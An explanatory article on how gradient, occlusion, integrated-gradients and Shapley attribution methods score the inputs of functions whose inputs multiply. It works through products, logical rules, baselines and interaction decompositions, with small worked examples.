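# Do gradient and occlusion attributions find the inputs that matter when inputs multiply each other?

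## What attribution methods compute, and what counts as a correct answer

An attribution method gives each input of a model a score for its part in one output. The model may be a formula with two variables or a neural network that labels photographs, where the inputs are pixels. Engineers use the scores to find out what a model relies on, and scientists use them to look for clues about the process behind their data. When the inputs have positions, as in an image, a map or a sequence, the scores arranged by position form a saliency map. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every one rests on assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent or to contribute. Those assumptions matter most when inputs multiply each other.

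The transport of water vapour past a point in moving air is a simple example, since it equals humidity times wind speed. Meteorologists commonly define atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the western United States, by this transport summed over the height of the atmosphere. Two rivers with equal transport can have quite different effects on the ground, so *Moisture‐ Versus Wind‐Dominated Flavors of Atmospheric Rivers* (2020) sorts them into "wet" and "windy" ones.

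Humidity times wind speed is 200 both for air that holds 10 grams of vapour per kilogram and moves at 20 metres per second, and for drier air that holds 5 grams and moves at 40. One more metre per second adds 10 to the product in the moist air but only 5 in the dry air, so the effect of the wind depends on the humidity. Removing either the wind or the vapour reduces the product to zero. If we attribute to each factor the drop caused by removing it, each gets the full 200, and the attributions add up to twice the product.

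### Five scores

Let f be the model, x its actual input with parts x₁ to xₙ, and f(x) the output. Most methods also need a baseline x′, which gives each part a reference value to represent its absence.

The **gradient** is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly:

∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. They interpreted a large value as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the classifier's score most. The gradient therefore describes how the score would respond to a small change from the current input, and it needs no baseline.

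**Gradient times input** multiplies that rate by the input's value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which gives what the input would have contributed as it rose from zero if the slope had been constant. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares this with the gradient alone, using a model in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000, so the first ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of an extra dollar and gradient × input measures the contribution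 of the money already invested.

**Occlusion** replaces one input by its baseline value, leaves the rest alone, and records the loss:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion measures how much the output would drop if one input alone were removed. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by sliding a grey square over a picture and observing the classifier's output.

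**Integrated gradients** come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance that the input moved:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The score is the part of the total change in output that came through input i as all the inputs moved in proportion. Ancona and colleagues show that, with a zero baseline, occlusion is also the input times an average gradient, but only that input moves while the others stay at their actual values.

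The **Shapley value** has its origin in game theory, as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Note how much the output changes when input i goes in, then average over every order in which the inputs could go in:

(1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)], summed over all n! orderings

B is the set of inputs that come before i in a given ordering, and v(B) is the output with the inputs in B at their actual values and all others at baseline. The score is the amount that input i adds to the output, averaged over all orderings. Calculating it exactly requires the output for every subset of inputs, about a million subsets for 20 inputs, so in practice people sample orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, regardless of the number of inputs.

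The choice of baseline determines what the scores measure. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For white digits on a black background they use an all-black image, and for DNA one of their choices is the background frequency of each of the four letters. For moisture transport, the baseline could be dry, still air, or it could be an average January day, in which case the scores measure what was unusual about the day being studied. They also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Its scores can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is also 293 kelvin, and switching to kelvin makes the score almost fifteen times larger although the weather is the same.

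Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, as defined here, both satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output minus the output at the baseline. The Shapley value does so because each ordering changes the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and the resulting changes in output add up to the total difference. Occlusion satisfies completeness when the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, and gradient times input does when the model is linear and the baseline is zero. Both can violate it on other functions. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic but fairly weak evidence of anything else, because a method that assigned the entire difference to the first input would also satisfy it.

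### Saturation

A function saturates when further changes in an input barely change its output. Consider a model with one input, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to about 0.99 at x = 1. Over the same range, the gradient falls from 5 to 5 × exp(−5), or about 0.03. Gradient times input is therefore also about 0.03, while occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give about 0.99.

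The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes to x from its current value, but it is off by a factor of about thirty as a measure of how much of the output came from x. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar example, in which the function goes completely flat, to argue against gradients. Their proposed axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. This axiom is rather weak, because the gradient of 0.03 on the smooth curve satisfies it.

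Saturation can also make the gradient rank inputs wrongly. Suppose a second input is added to give 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂, and both inputs are 1. The gradient is 0.03 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ first, although x₁ contributes 0.99 to the output and x₂ contributes only 0.1. The inputs don't multiply each other in this function, so when a gradient score fails on a problem that contains products, the products may not be the cause. Checking whether they are requires a comparison with the same problem without products.

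Occlusion can fail in a similar way when there are two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs zero, as does the gradient. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input one half.

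### Interaction and correlation

That ceiling is an example of an interaction. Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), say that two inputs interact if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. In a smooth function, two inputs interact if the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ is nonzero somewhere in the region the data cover. For humidity times wind speed, this derivative is 1 everywhere.

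Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses a version without derivatives to separate an input's effect on its own from its effect in combination with others. For two inputs, it is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This gives 200 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 200 for the moist air and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the sum with a ceiling. A positive number means that the inputs have to be present together to have their full effect, and a negative one means that each can substitute for the other.

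A function with no interactions is additively separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. The terms can be nonlinear, as in the saturation example with x₁ and x₂. The slope for one input does not depend on the others, so it makes no difference whether the others are at their baseline, at their final values or in between. Occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value therefore all give the same scores if they share a baseline. If their scores differ despite a shared baseline, the function contains an interaction. A product of two inputs is enough to make occlusion's scores differ from those of integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which still match each other.

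Correlation between inputs is different from interaction. Two inputs are correlated when some values of one tend to occur with some values of the other. This is a property of the data and can be measured without a model. If winter storms bring moist air and strong wind together, humidity and wind speed are correlated, whether the quantity of interest is their product or their sum.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example in which an interaction between two inputs and a correlation between them hide each other. It uses predictive power, the share of a target's variation across a whole dataset that a set of inputs can account for, which is a coarser measure than a score for one output. If the target is X₁ + X₂ and the inputs are independent with equal variance, each input alone accounts for half of the variation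 and both together account for all of it. Now add √6 × X₁X₂ to the target and let the inputs be normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The shares are still a half, a half and one. The interaction raises what the pair can do jointly, the correlation makes the inputs partly redundant, and at these values the two effects cancel exactly. No one could tell from these three figures alone whether the target was a plain sum or a sum with a large product in it.

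Correlated inputs can also lead a model to learn interactions that don't exist in the world. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training row, and the true rule is x₁². A model that computes x₁ × x₂ fits the data perfectly. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* calls such interactions spurious and warns that even a highly accurate model can contain them.

### The truth about the data and the truth about the model

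The correct attribution for that model depends on whether it is meant to explain the process that made the data, in which x₂ is irrelevant, or the trained model, in which x₂ matters exactly as much as x₁. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate these two kinds of ground truth and choose the model's, because they think an explanation should describe how the model reached its output, even if the way it did so was flawed.

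*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the use. Someone refused a loan by a bank wants to know what to change, and only inputs that the bank's model reads can help. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in the particular model. If two genes rise and fall together and the model happens to use only one, the other is still worth testing.

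The choice affects the calculation by determining how absent inputs are filled in. The Shapley value above replaces them with baseline values, regardless of the other inputs. One can instead use their expected values given the present inputs. Take a model f(x) = x₁ and data in which x₂ is always a copy of x₁. With baseline values, x₁ gets all the credit. With expected values, x₁ and x₂ each get half, because knowing either one is enough to know the other, even though the model never uses x₂. Baseline values also have a drawback, since they can give the model combinations that never occur in the data, such as an x₂ that differs from x₁.

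Attribution is hard to test on ordinary data because the inputs that matter in the data may not be the ones the model uses. If a saliency map misses the object in a photograph, the method may have failed, or the network may really have used the background. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish among errors in the attribution method, errors in the model, and side effects of altering the input. The usual solution is to test on a function the experimenter has written. If the experimenter applies the attribution method directly to that function, the same inputs matter in the data and the model. If the experimenter trains a network on data generated from the function, this holds only as far as the network learned the function, and when inputs are correlated, low prediction error does not show that it did.

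### Three standards, and the top-k score

Even when the function is known, attributions can be held to three standards of correctness. The weakest is identifying the relevant inputs, those that enter the function and so can change its output. A stricter standard is ranking them correctly, and the strictest is giving each its correct share. Suppose the true contributions of three inputs are 10, 2 and 0. Scores of 5, 6 and 1 place the two relevant inputs above the third but in the wrong order. Scores of 7, 5 and 0 give the right order but the wrong shares, and a completeness check would miss the error because they still add up to 12.

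Once the baseline is fixed, each input's correct share in an additively separable function is the change in its own term, but the correct share is open to dispute when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input a half. Both sets of scores are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". This seems right, so a test of shares on a function with products partly measures agreement with whichever convention the tester chose.

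Testing whether a method finds the relevant positions is safer, because the correct answer depends much less on convention. However, relevance is defined for the whole function, while an attribution is computed for one input. In still air, for example, the transport is zero at any humidity, so a score of zero for humidity is reasonable on that day even though humidity is in the formula. Averaging over many inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

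The usual measure for this standard is the top-k score. If k positions are relevant, the score is the share of them that are among the k positions with the highest attribution scores. The order and size of the scores within the top k don't affect the result. The tester has to decide whether to rank by signed score or by absolute size, since an input that pushes the output down can have a large negative score, which would put it last in a signed ranking. The tester also has to know k, which is rarely possible outside constructed problems.

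A top-k score means little without its chance level. If n inputs are ranked at random, each relevant input has a k/n chance of landing in the top k, so the expected score is k/n. Guessing therefore scores 0.5 on average with 2 relevant inputs out of 4, but only 0.01 with 10 out of 1,000, where a score of 0.5 would be fifty times the chance level. The measure is also coarse when k is small. With k = 2, a single case can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so it takes many cases to tell whether a mediocre method did well by luck.

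## A product of a few numbers, worked by hand

Humidity times wind speed is a product of the simplest kind, with two factors that each appear once. In other formulas a factor appears to a higher power. The power that a turbine can draw from the wind, for instance, grows with the cube of the wind speed. To cover both cases, take a product of powers of n positive inputs:

f(x) = x₁^m₁ × x₂^m₂ × … × xₙ^mₙ

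Every exponent is at least 1, and M is their sum. With a baseline of zero, all five scores have short formulas.

Differentiating xᵢ^mᵢ brings down the exponent and lowers the power by one, so the gradient of the product f with respect to xᵢ is mᵢf/xᵢ. Multiplying by xᵢ gives mᵢf for gradient times input. Setting any xᵢ to zero makes the product zero, so occlusion gives every factor the full f.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At a fraction α of the way, every input is α times its final value, so the gradient is α^(M−1) times the gradient at the end. The average of α^(M−1) for α between 0 and 1 is 1/M, so the score is gradient times input, divided by M. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives the same formula and points out that it divides the product among the inputs in proportion to their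 exponents.

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. The product stays at zero until the last input is added, so that input contributes all of f. Each input comes last in 1/n of the orderings, so each gets f/n.

| Method | Score of factor i | Sum over the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | mᵢf/xᵢ | depends on the values |
| Gradient times input | mᵢf | M × f |
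| Occlusion | f | n × f |
| Integrated gradients | f × mᵢ/M | f |
| Shapley value | f/n | f |

When every exponent is 1, the last four rows give only two different answers. Gradient times input and occlusion both give f, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give f/n. The same methods agree for any multilinear function, which is a sum of terms in which no input has a power above 1. Such a function is a straight line in each input taken alone, so the slope times the input is exactly the change from setting that input to zero, and gradient times input matches occlusion. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, use the match between integrated gradients and Shapley values to replace a slow Shapley calculation with a fast one.

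The product x₁x₂x₃ is 1 at (0.1, 2, 5). The gradient for each factor is the product of the other two, so the smallest factor has the largest gradient and ranks first. The gradients here are 10, 0.5 and 0.2. The other methods rank all three factors equally, with scores of 1 from gradient times input and occlusion and 1/3 from integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

The gradient ranks the factors correctly for steps of equal size. Adding 0.1 to x₁ doubles the product, while adding 0.1 to x₃ raises it by only 2 percent. But equal steps mean little when the factors have different units. If x₁ is a mass of 0.1 kilograms, recording it as 100 grams reduces its gradient from 10 to 0.01 and moves it from first place to last. Gradient times input stays at 1 because it describes the effect of an equal percentage change, and a 1 percent increase in any of the three factors raises the product by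 1 percent.

### A product next to a separate term

Most functions contain more than one term, as in x₁x₂x₃ + 0.5x₄, which equals 1.5 when all four inputs are 1. Occlusion, the gradient, and gradient times input each give 1 to every factor of the product and 0.5 to x₄. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give 1/3 to each factor and 0.5 to x₄. All five calculations are correct, but the first three methods rank x₄ last and the other two rank it first.

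If only one input can be removed, occlusion picks an input whose removal lowers the output most. Removing x₁ lowers it by 1, while removing x₄ lowers it by 0.5. Integrated gradients is the better guide for removing two inputs. Its two highest scores belong to x₄ and one factor of the product, and removing both lowers the output by the full 1.5. Occlusion's two highest scores belong to two factors of the product, and removing both lowers the output by only 1, because removing the first already reduces the product to zero.

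More generally, suppose a product of n different factors has the value P and a separate term has the value c. Occlusion ranks the separate term first only if c is larger than P, but integrated gradients rank it first whenever c is larger than P/n. With ten factors, integrated gradients rank a term slightly larger than a tenth of the product above every factor.

This doesn't affect the top-k score here, since all four inputs are relevant. It can affect the score when a trained network replaces the formula, because a network usually responds slightly to irrelevant inputs. If those responses produce scores of around 0.1, integrated gradients can hardly distinguish them from the factors of a ten-factor product with the value 1, while occlusion still gives each factor a score of 1. Whether this gives occlusion an advantage depends on how large its own errors are.

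### AND, OR and XOR

Logical rules take inputs of 0 or 1. Gradients need values in between, so the rules have to become smooth functions that agree with them at 0 and 1. The simplest choices are x₁x₂ for AND, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR, and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for XOR. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each of the two inputs gets these scores:

| Rule | Output | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
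|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input equals the gradient here because both inputs are 1.

For OR, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is zero when x₂ is 1. Either input alone makes the rule true, so when both are 1, changing just one of them slightly has no effect, as in the network whose output is a sum capped at 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline, where both inputs equal α, so each input gets the average of 1 − α, which is 1/2.

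For XOR with both inputs at 1, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂ = −1. Occlusion also gives −1, since removing one input changes the output from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient falls evenly from 1 to −1, so it averages zero. The Shapley value is also zero, because the first input added raises the output to 1, the second lowers it back to 0, and each input comes first half the time.

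Any complete method that treats the two inputs alike, not just integrated gradients, gives both inputs to XOR a score of zero at (1, 1). The output there equals the output at the baseline, so completeness requires the two scores to add up to zero. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found that in a neural network that represents XOR, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the same attributions when both inputs were on as when both were off. Telling the two cases apart required a score for the pair.

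Averaging the size of each variable's score over the four possible inputs would identify both variables as relevant under every method, even though two of the methods fail completely at (1, 1). At (1, 0), where XOR is true, all the methods with a baseline give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, and at (0, 1) they do the reverse. The average size of each variable's score is 1 for the gradient, 1/2 for occlusion, and 1/4 for integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

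A subtler problem is that different smooth functions can fit the same logical rule. Both (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ agree with XOR at all four corners, but at (1, 1) the first has a gradient of zero and the second has a gradient of −1 in each input. Integrated gradients can change too. For OR, the function x₁ + x₂ − x₁²x₂ has the right values at the corners, but integrated gradients give 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ instead of a half each. Occlusion and the Shapley value stay the same because they use only the values at the corners. Training on zeros and ones gives a network no signal about what should happen in between, which is a reason to be cautious about gradient scores for networks trained on logical rules.

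The numbers used to encode true and false also affect the attributions. With inputs of −1 and 1, XOR is the product x₁x₂ apart from its sign, and a baseline of zero lies halfway between the two values. Integrated gradients then give each input half of the output for every combination of inputs. The table has zeros because its baseline is "both conditions false", where XOR has the same output as when both are true.

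### A factor of zero, and other baselines

Suppose x₁x₂ has the input (0, 5). Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give zero to both inputs, because the output is zero both here and at the baseline. The gradient gives 5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so it identifies the factor keeping the product at zero. This could be useful to someone who wants to raise the output. The gradient no longer identifies these factors when two of them are zero. At (0, 0, 5), every gradient of x₁x₂x₃ is zero, because changing any one input leaves the product at zero.

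A related problem arises in images, because a black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that inputs at or near zero therefore never appear on the attribution map, and that such maps mostly fail to highlight dark objects. The problem is worse in a product, because a factor at its zero baseline also sets the scores of the factors it multiplies to zero.

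Whether a score of zero is an error depends on what an input value of zero means. A baseline has to be a value the input can take, so, as Ancona and colleagues note, a network cannot distinguish a real input that equals the baseline from a placeholder for a missing one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an input at its baseline value as absent, which makes the score of zero correct. That definition is natural for a word missing from a sentence but awkward for wind speed, where zero is a valid measurement of still air.

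A non-zero baseline changes the calculation. Write dᵢ for xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the distance that each input moves from its baseline. For x₁x₂ the change in output is

f(x) − f(x′) = x′₂d₁ + x′₁d₂ + d₁d₂

The term x′₂d₁ is the change in the product when only x₁ moves from its baseline, and x′₁d₂ is the change when only x₂ moves. The joint term d₁d₂ is nonzero only when both inputs move. Occlusion gives each input the full joint term, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input half.

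The moist air in the earlier example has 10 grams of vapour per kilogram and a wind of 20 metres per second. If an average January day has 5 grams and 15 metres per second, the transport is 200 on the day in question and 75 on the average day, a difference of 125. With the average day as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute 87.5 of this difference to humidity and 37.5 to wind. With a baseline of zero, they attributed 100 to each. Humidity now ranks first because it is twice its average value, while the wind is only a third above average.

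Occlusion gives 100 to humidity and 50 to wind, which together exceed the difference by 25. With a zero baseline, the excess was 200. As the baseline moves closer to the input, the joint term shrinks relative to the rest, and the methods disagree less about a product. The non-zero baseline also allows a factor of zero to receive a non-zero score. In still air with 10 grams of vapour, integrated gradients give −112.5 to wind and 37.5 to humidity, so wind has the larger score in absolute size.

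Sarpong and Commey use x₁x₂ at (1, 1) to show how much the choice of baseline can change the attributions. Integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each input with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with a baseline of (1, 0). Both answers are correct. With the second baseline, x₁ stays at 1, so it cannot account for any of the change in the product.

### Inputs that the function does not contain

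So far every input has been a factor or a term, but testing whether a method finds the relevant inputs also requires inputs that the function doesn't use. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define such an input as one whose value never affects the output, whatever the other inputs are. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so gradient times input and integrated gradients are zero too. Replacing it with its baseline never changes the output, so its occlusion score and Shapley value are also zero. This holds for both products and sums, provided that the function is known exactly and removed inputs are replaced by fixed baseline values.

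On an exactly known function, these methods always give an irrelevant input a score of zero. If the tester ranks inputs by absolute score, the top-k score can therefore fall below 1 only when a relevant input also scores zero and ties with the irrelevant ones. Suppose there are a hundred inputs, all equal to 1, and only x₁ and x₂ enter the function. If the function is the smooth XOR, occlusion and the gradient get a perfect top-2 score, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give zero to all hundred inputs. Breaking those ties at random yields an expected score of 0.02. If the function is the smooth OR, integrated gradients and the Shapley value get the perfect score, and occlusion and the gradient give zero to every input. Ranking by signed score would also make occlusion fail on XOR, because its scores of −1 for x₁ and x₂ fall below the 98 zeros.

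A zero score doesn't show that an input is irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish an input that has no effect anywhere, one that has no effect in some region around the current point, and one whose gradient is zero at the point itself. Each condition implies the next, but the last doesn't imply either of the others. For OR, both gradients are zero at (1, 1), but both are 0.1 at (0.9, 0.9).

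When occlusion replaces several inputs at once, it can credit inputs that aren't in the function. For example, it assigns the same drop in output to every pixel under Zeiler and Fergus's grey square.

Suppose five inputs in a row all equal 1. Occlusion sets three neighbours at a time to 0, and each input's score is the average drop in output over the patches that cover it. If the output is 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₄, the three possible patches lower it by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the five inputs score 0.5, 0.75, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.5. The irrelevant inputs score too high, but the two relevant ones still rank first. If the output is x₂x₄ instead, every patch covers at least one of the factors and lowers the output by 1, so all five inputs score 1 and the ranking no longer distinguishes the inputs that matter from those that don't.

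Larger patches also have an advantage. For OR at (1, 1), replacing either input alone changes nothing, but replacing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a patch that covers both detects an effect that occluding single inputs misses. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with grey squares of several sizes and found that the attributions concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger squares. Larger patches are therefore less likely to miss redundant inputs but more likely to credit inputs that merely share a patch with important ones, and a product makes this second problem worse.

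### Why one number per input cannot describe an interaction

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a common account of these results. It expands the model as a Taylor series around the baseline, a sum of products of powers. A term that contains only one input is an independent effect of that input, and a term that contains several is an interaction effect of that group. The paper proves that fourteen attribution methods all compute weighted sums of these effects. The methods differ in the weights, which set how much of each effect goes to each input.

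Their example is a model that recognises a study room from three objects, each present (1) or absent (0):

3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

With the book, desk and lamp all present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the interaction of all three objects adds 2. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect plus a third of the interaction, about 3.67, and gives the desk and the lamp about 0.67 each. Occlusion gives each object the whole interaction, so the book gets 5 and the others get 2 each, for a total of 9.

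The same decomposition explains the table for logical rules. XOR consists of an independent effect of 1 for each input and an interaction of −2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input half of the interaction, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. Occlusion gives each input all of it, so its score is 1 − 2 = −1. OR has the same independent effects but an interaction of −1, so each input scores 1/2 under the first two methods and 0 under occlusion. A relevant input scores zero when its own effect and its share of the interaction cancel, which happens for different rules because the methods assign different shares.

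Gradient times input gives each factor of a pure product the full mᵢf, although Deng and colleagues list it as a method that allocates only one independent effect, which could suggest that it gives the factors nothing. Their description treats the model as if it were linear, with the slope it has at the actual input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the theory, makes this easier to see because it expands the model around the input. Gradient times input is the first-order part of that expansion. For x₁x₂ the first-order part adds up to 2f, and the second-order term that the method leaves out would bring the total back to f.

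In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. It should cover nearly all terms of the expansion, it should give no part of an effect to inputs outside the group that produced it, and the parts of each effect should add up to the whole. Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Occlusion violates the third because it gives the full interaction to every input in the group, and occlusion by patches also violates the second. They also note that satisfying the principles doesn't make an attribution ideal. For XOR, two methods that satisfy all three give zero to both relevant inputs.

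They also checked that the formulas reproduce the methods' actual scores. The error was at most 0.16 percent on quadratic polynomials, and at most 2.69 percent on a small network trained on handwritten digits, for the seven methods they tried. The network test was easier than it would have been with a black image as the baseline, because its baseline was the input plus random noise, and the higher-order terms that the check left out shrink as the baseline gets closer to the input.

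No change to the weights can remove the problem, as a property called Sensitivity-n shows. Ancona and colleagues say a method satisfies Sensitivity-n when, for every group of n inputs, their scores add up to the drop in output from removing them all. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, and completeness is the case where the group contains every input. Ideally, a method would satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, so its scores would predict the effect of removing any group of inputs.

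No pair of scores for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) can match the effect of every removal. Removing x₁ alone lowers the product from 1 to 0, so its score must be 1, and the same goes for x₂. Removing both also lowers the product by 1, so the two scores must add up to 1, but they add up to 2. With more inputs, the number of possible removals grows much faster than the number of scores. Three inputs have three scores and seven possible removals, while ten inputs have ten scores and 1,023 possible removals.

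Ancona and colleagues contrast linear models, where all their methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, with all other models. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two inputs whose joint removal changes the output by something other than the sum of the changes from removing each separately. This is false for additively separable functions such as x₁² + x₂², for which occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value correctly predict the effect of every removal.

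Since no method can pass in full, they measured how close each one comes. For group sizes from one input to about 80 percent of the inputs, they drew a hundred random groups per example and correlated each group's summed scores with the drop in output when that group was removed. Occlusion did best for single inputs, as it must by definition, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients did better for large groups. All the methods agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews, which behaved almost linearly.

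In one example from their study, a network had to recognise a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion did not. When the experimenters removed pixels in order of their scores, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The same trade-off appeared in x₁x₂x₃ + 0.5x₄, where the best ranking for removing one input was no longer the best for removing two.

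### How should a product be divided?

How a method weights an interaction can change which input ranks first, even in a function of two inputs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) works through x₁ + x₁x₂² with a zero baseline for three methods. All three credit x₁ with its own term, but they treat the interaction, x₁x₂², differently. Gradient times input credits the whole interaction to x₁ and twice the interaction to x₂. Integrated gradients give one third of it to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, and the Shapley value gives half to each. At (1, 2) the term x₁ is 1, the interaction is 4 and the output is 5. The figures for the gradient and occlusion follow from their definitions.

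| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | x₁ |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 8 | x₂ |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | x₁ |
| Integrated gradients | 2.33 | 2.67 | x₂ |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | x₁ |

Baniecki and colleagues then split each score into the part that remains when the other input is at its baseline and the part that depends on the other input. Under integrated gradients, x₁ gets 1 on its own and 1.33 through x₂, while all of x₂'s 2.67 depends on x₁. The single scores don't show that removing x₁ makes the output zero, while removing x₂ leaves 1.

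The argument for giving every factor the full product, as occlusion does, is that every factor is necessary. If a machine runs only when two switches are closed, opening either one stops it, so it would be misleading to call each switch half responsible. The scores add up to more than the output, but that matters only if they are meant to sum to it. The argument for the gradient, as in the investment example, is that it shows which small adjustment would raise the output most. Gradient times input, divided by the output, gives the same information in percentages. In x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2), a 1 percent increase in x₂ raises the output by about 1.6 percent, and a 1 percent increase in x₁ raises it by 1 percent.

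The Shapley value gives each factor an equal share of the output. The output disappears whichever factor is missing, so removing factors gives no reason to favour one of them, and the scores must add up to the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that this ignores what the function does between the baseline and the input. They take x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half to each input, which they call "unsophisticated" and contrary to intuition, given that the formula is known. Integrated gradients give 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂.

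Their objection comes from a more general theory. They define a pure interaction, or synergy function, of a group of inputs as a function that depends on every input in the group and no others, and that is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Any function is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way. For example, with a zero baseline, 7 + x₁² + x₁x₂² splits into the constant 7, a piece x₁² for the first input alone, and a piece x₁x₂² for the pair. An attribution method that treats sums of functions term by term is therefore defined by how it divides each piece among the inputs. The Shapley value uses only the size of the piece and which inputs are in the group, while integrated gradients also use the shape of the piece.

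The volume of a box with a square base supports their objection. If L is the side of the base and h is the height, the volume is L²h. Integrated gradients give two thirds of it to L and one third to h, while the Shapley value gives half to each. If the length and width are instead separate inputs with equal values, both methods give each of the three edges a third, so the two edges of the base get two thirds between them. Recording those two edges as a single number doesn't change their share under integrated gradients, but reduces it from two thirds to a half under the Shapley value.

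Suppose the data for the same box record the area of the base, A, instead of its side. The volume is then A × h, and integrated gradients give the base and the height a half each, although the box hasn't changed. Their shares depend on whether someone chose to measure a length or an area, while the Shapley value gives a half each in both cases. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example, recording x₁¹⁰⁰ directly as the input would lower its share under integrated gradients from 100/101 to a half. So the objection is convincing when the exponent reflects something real about the inputs, such as two edges that vary together, and much weaker when it reflects how people usually measure them.

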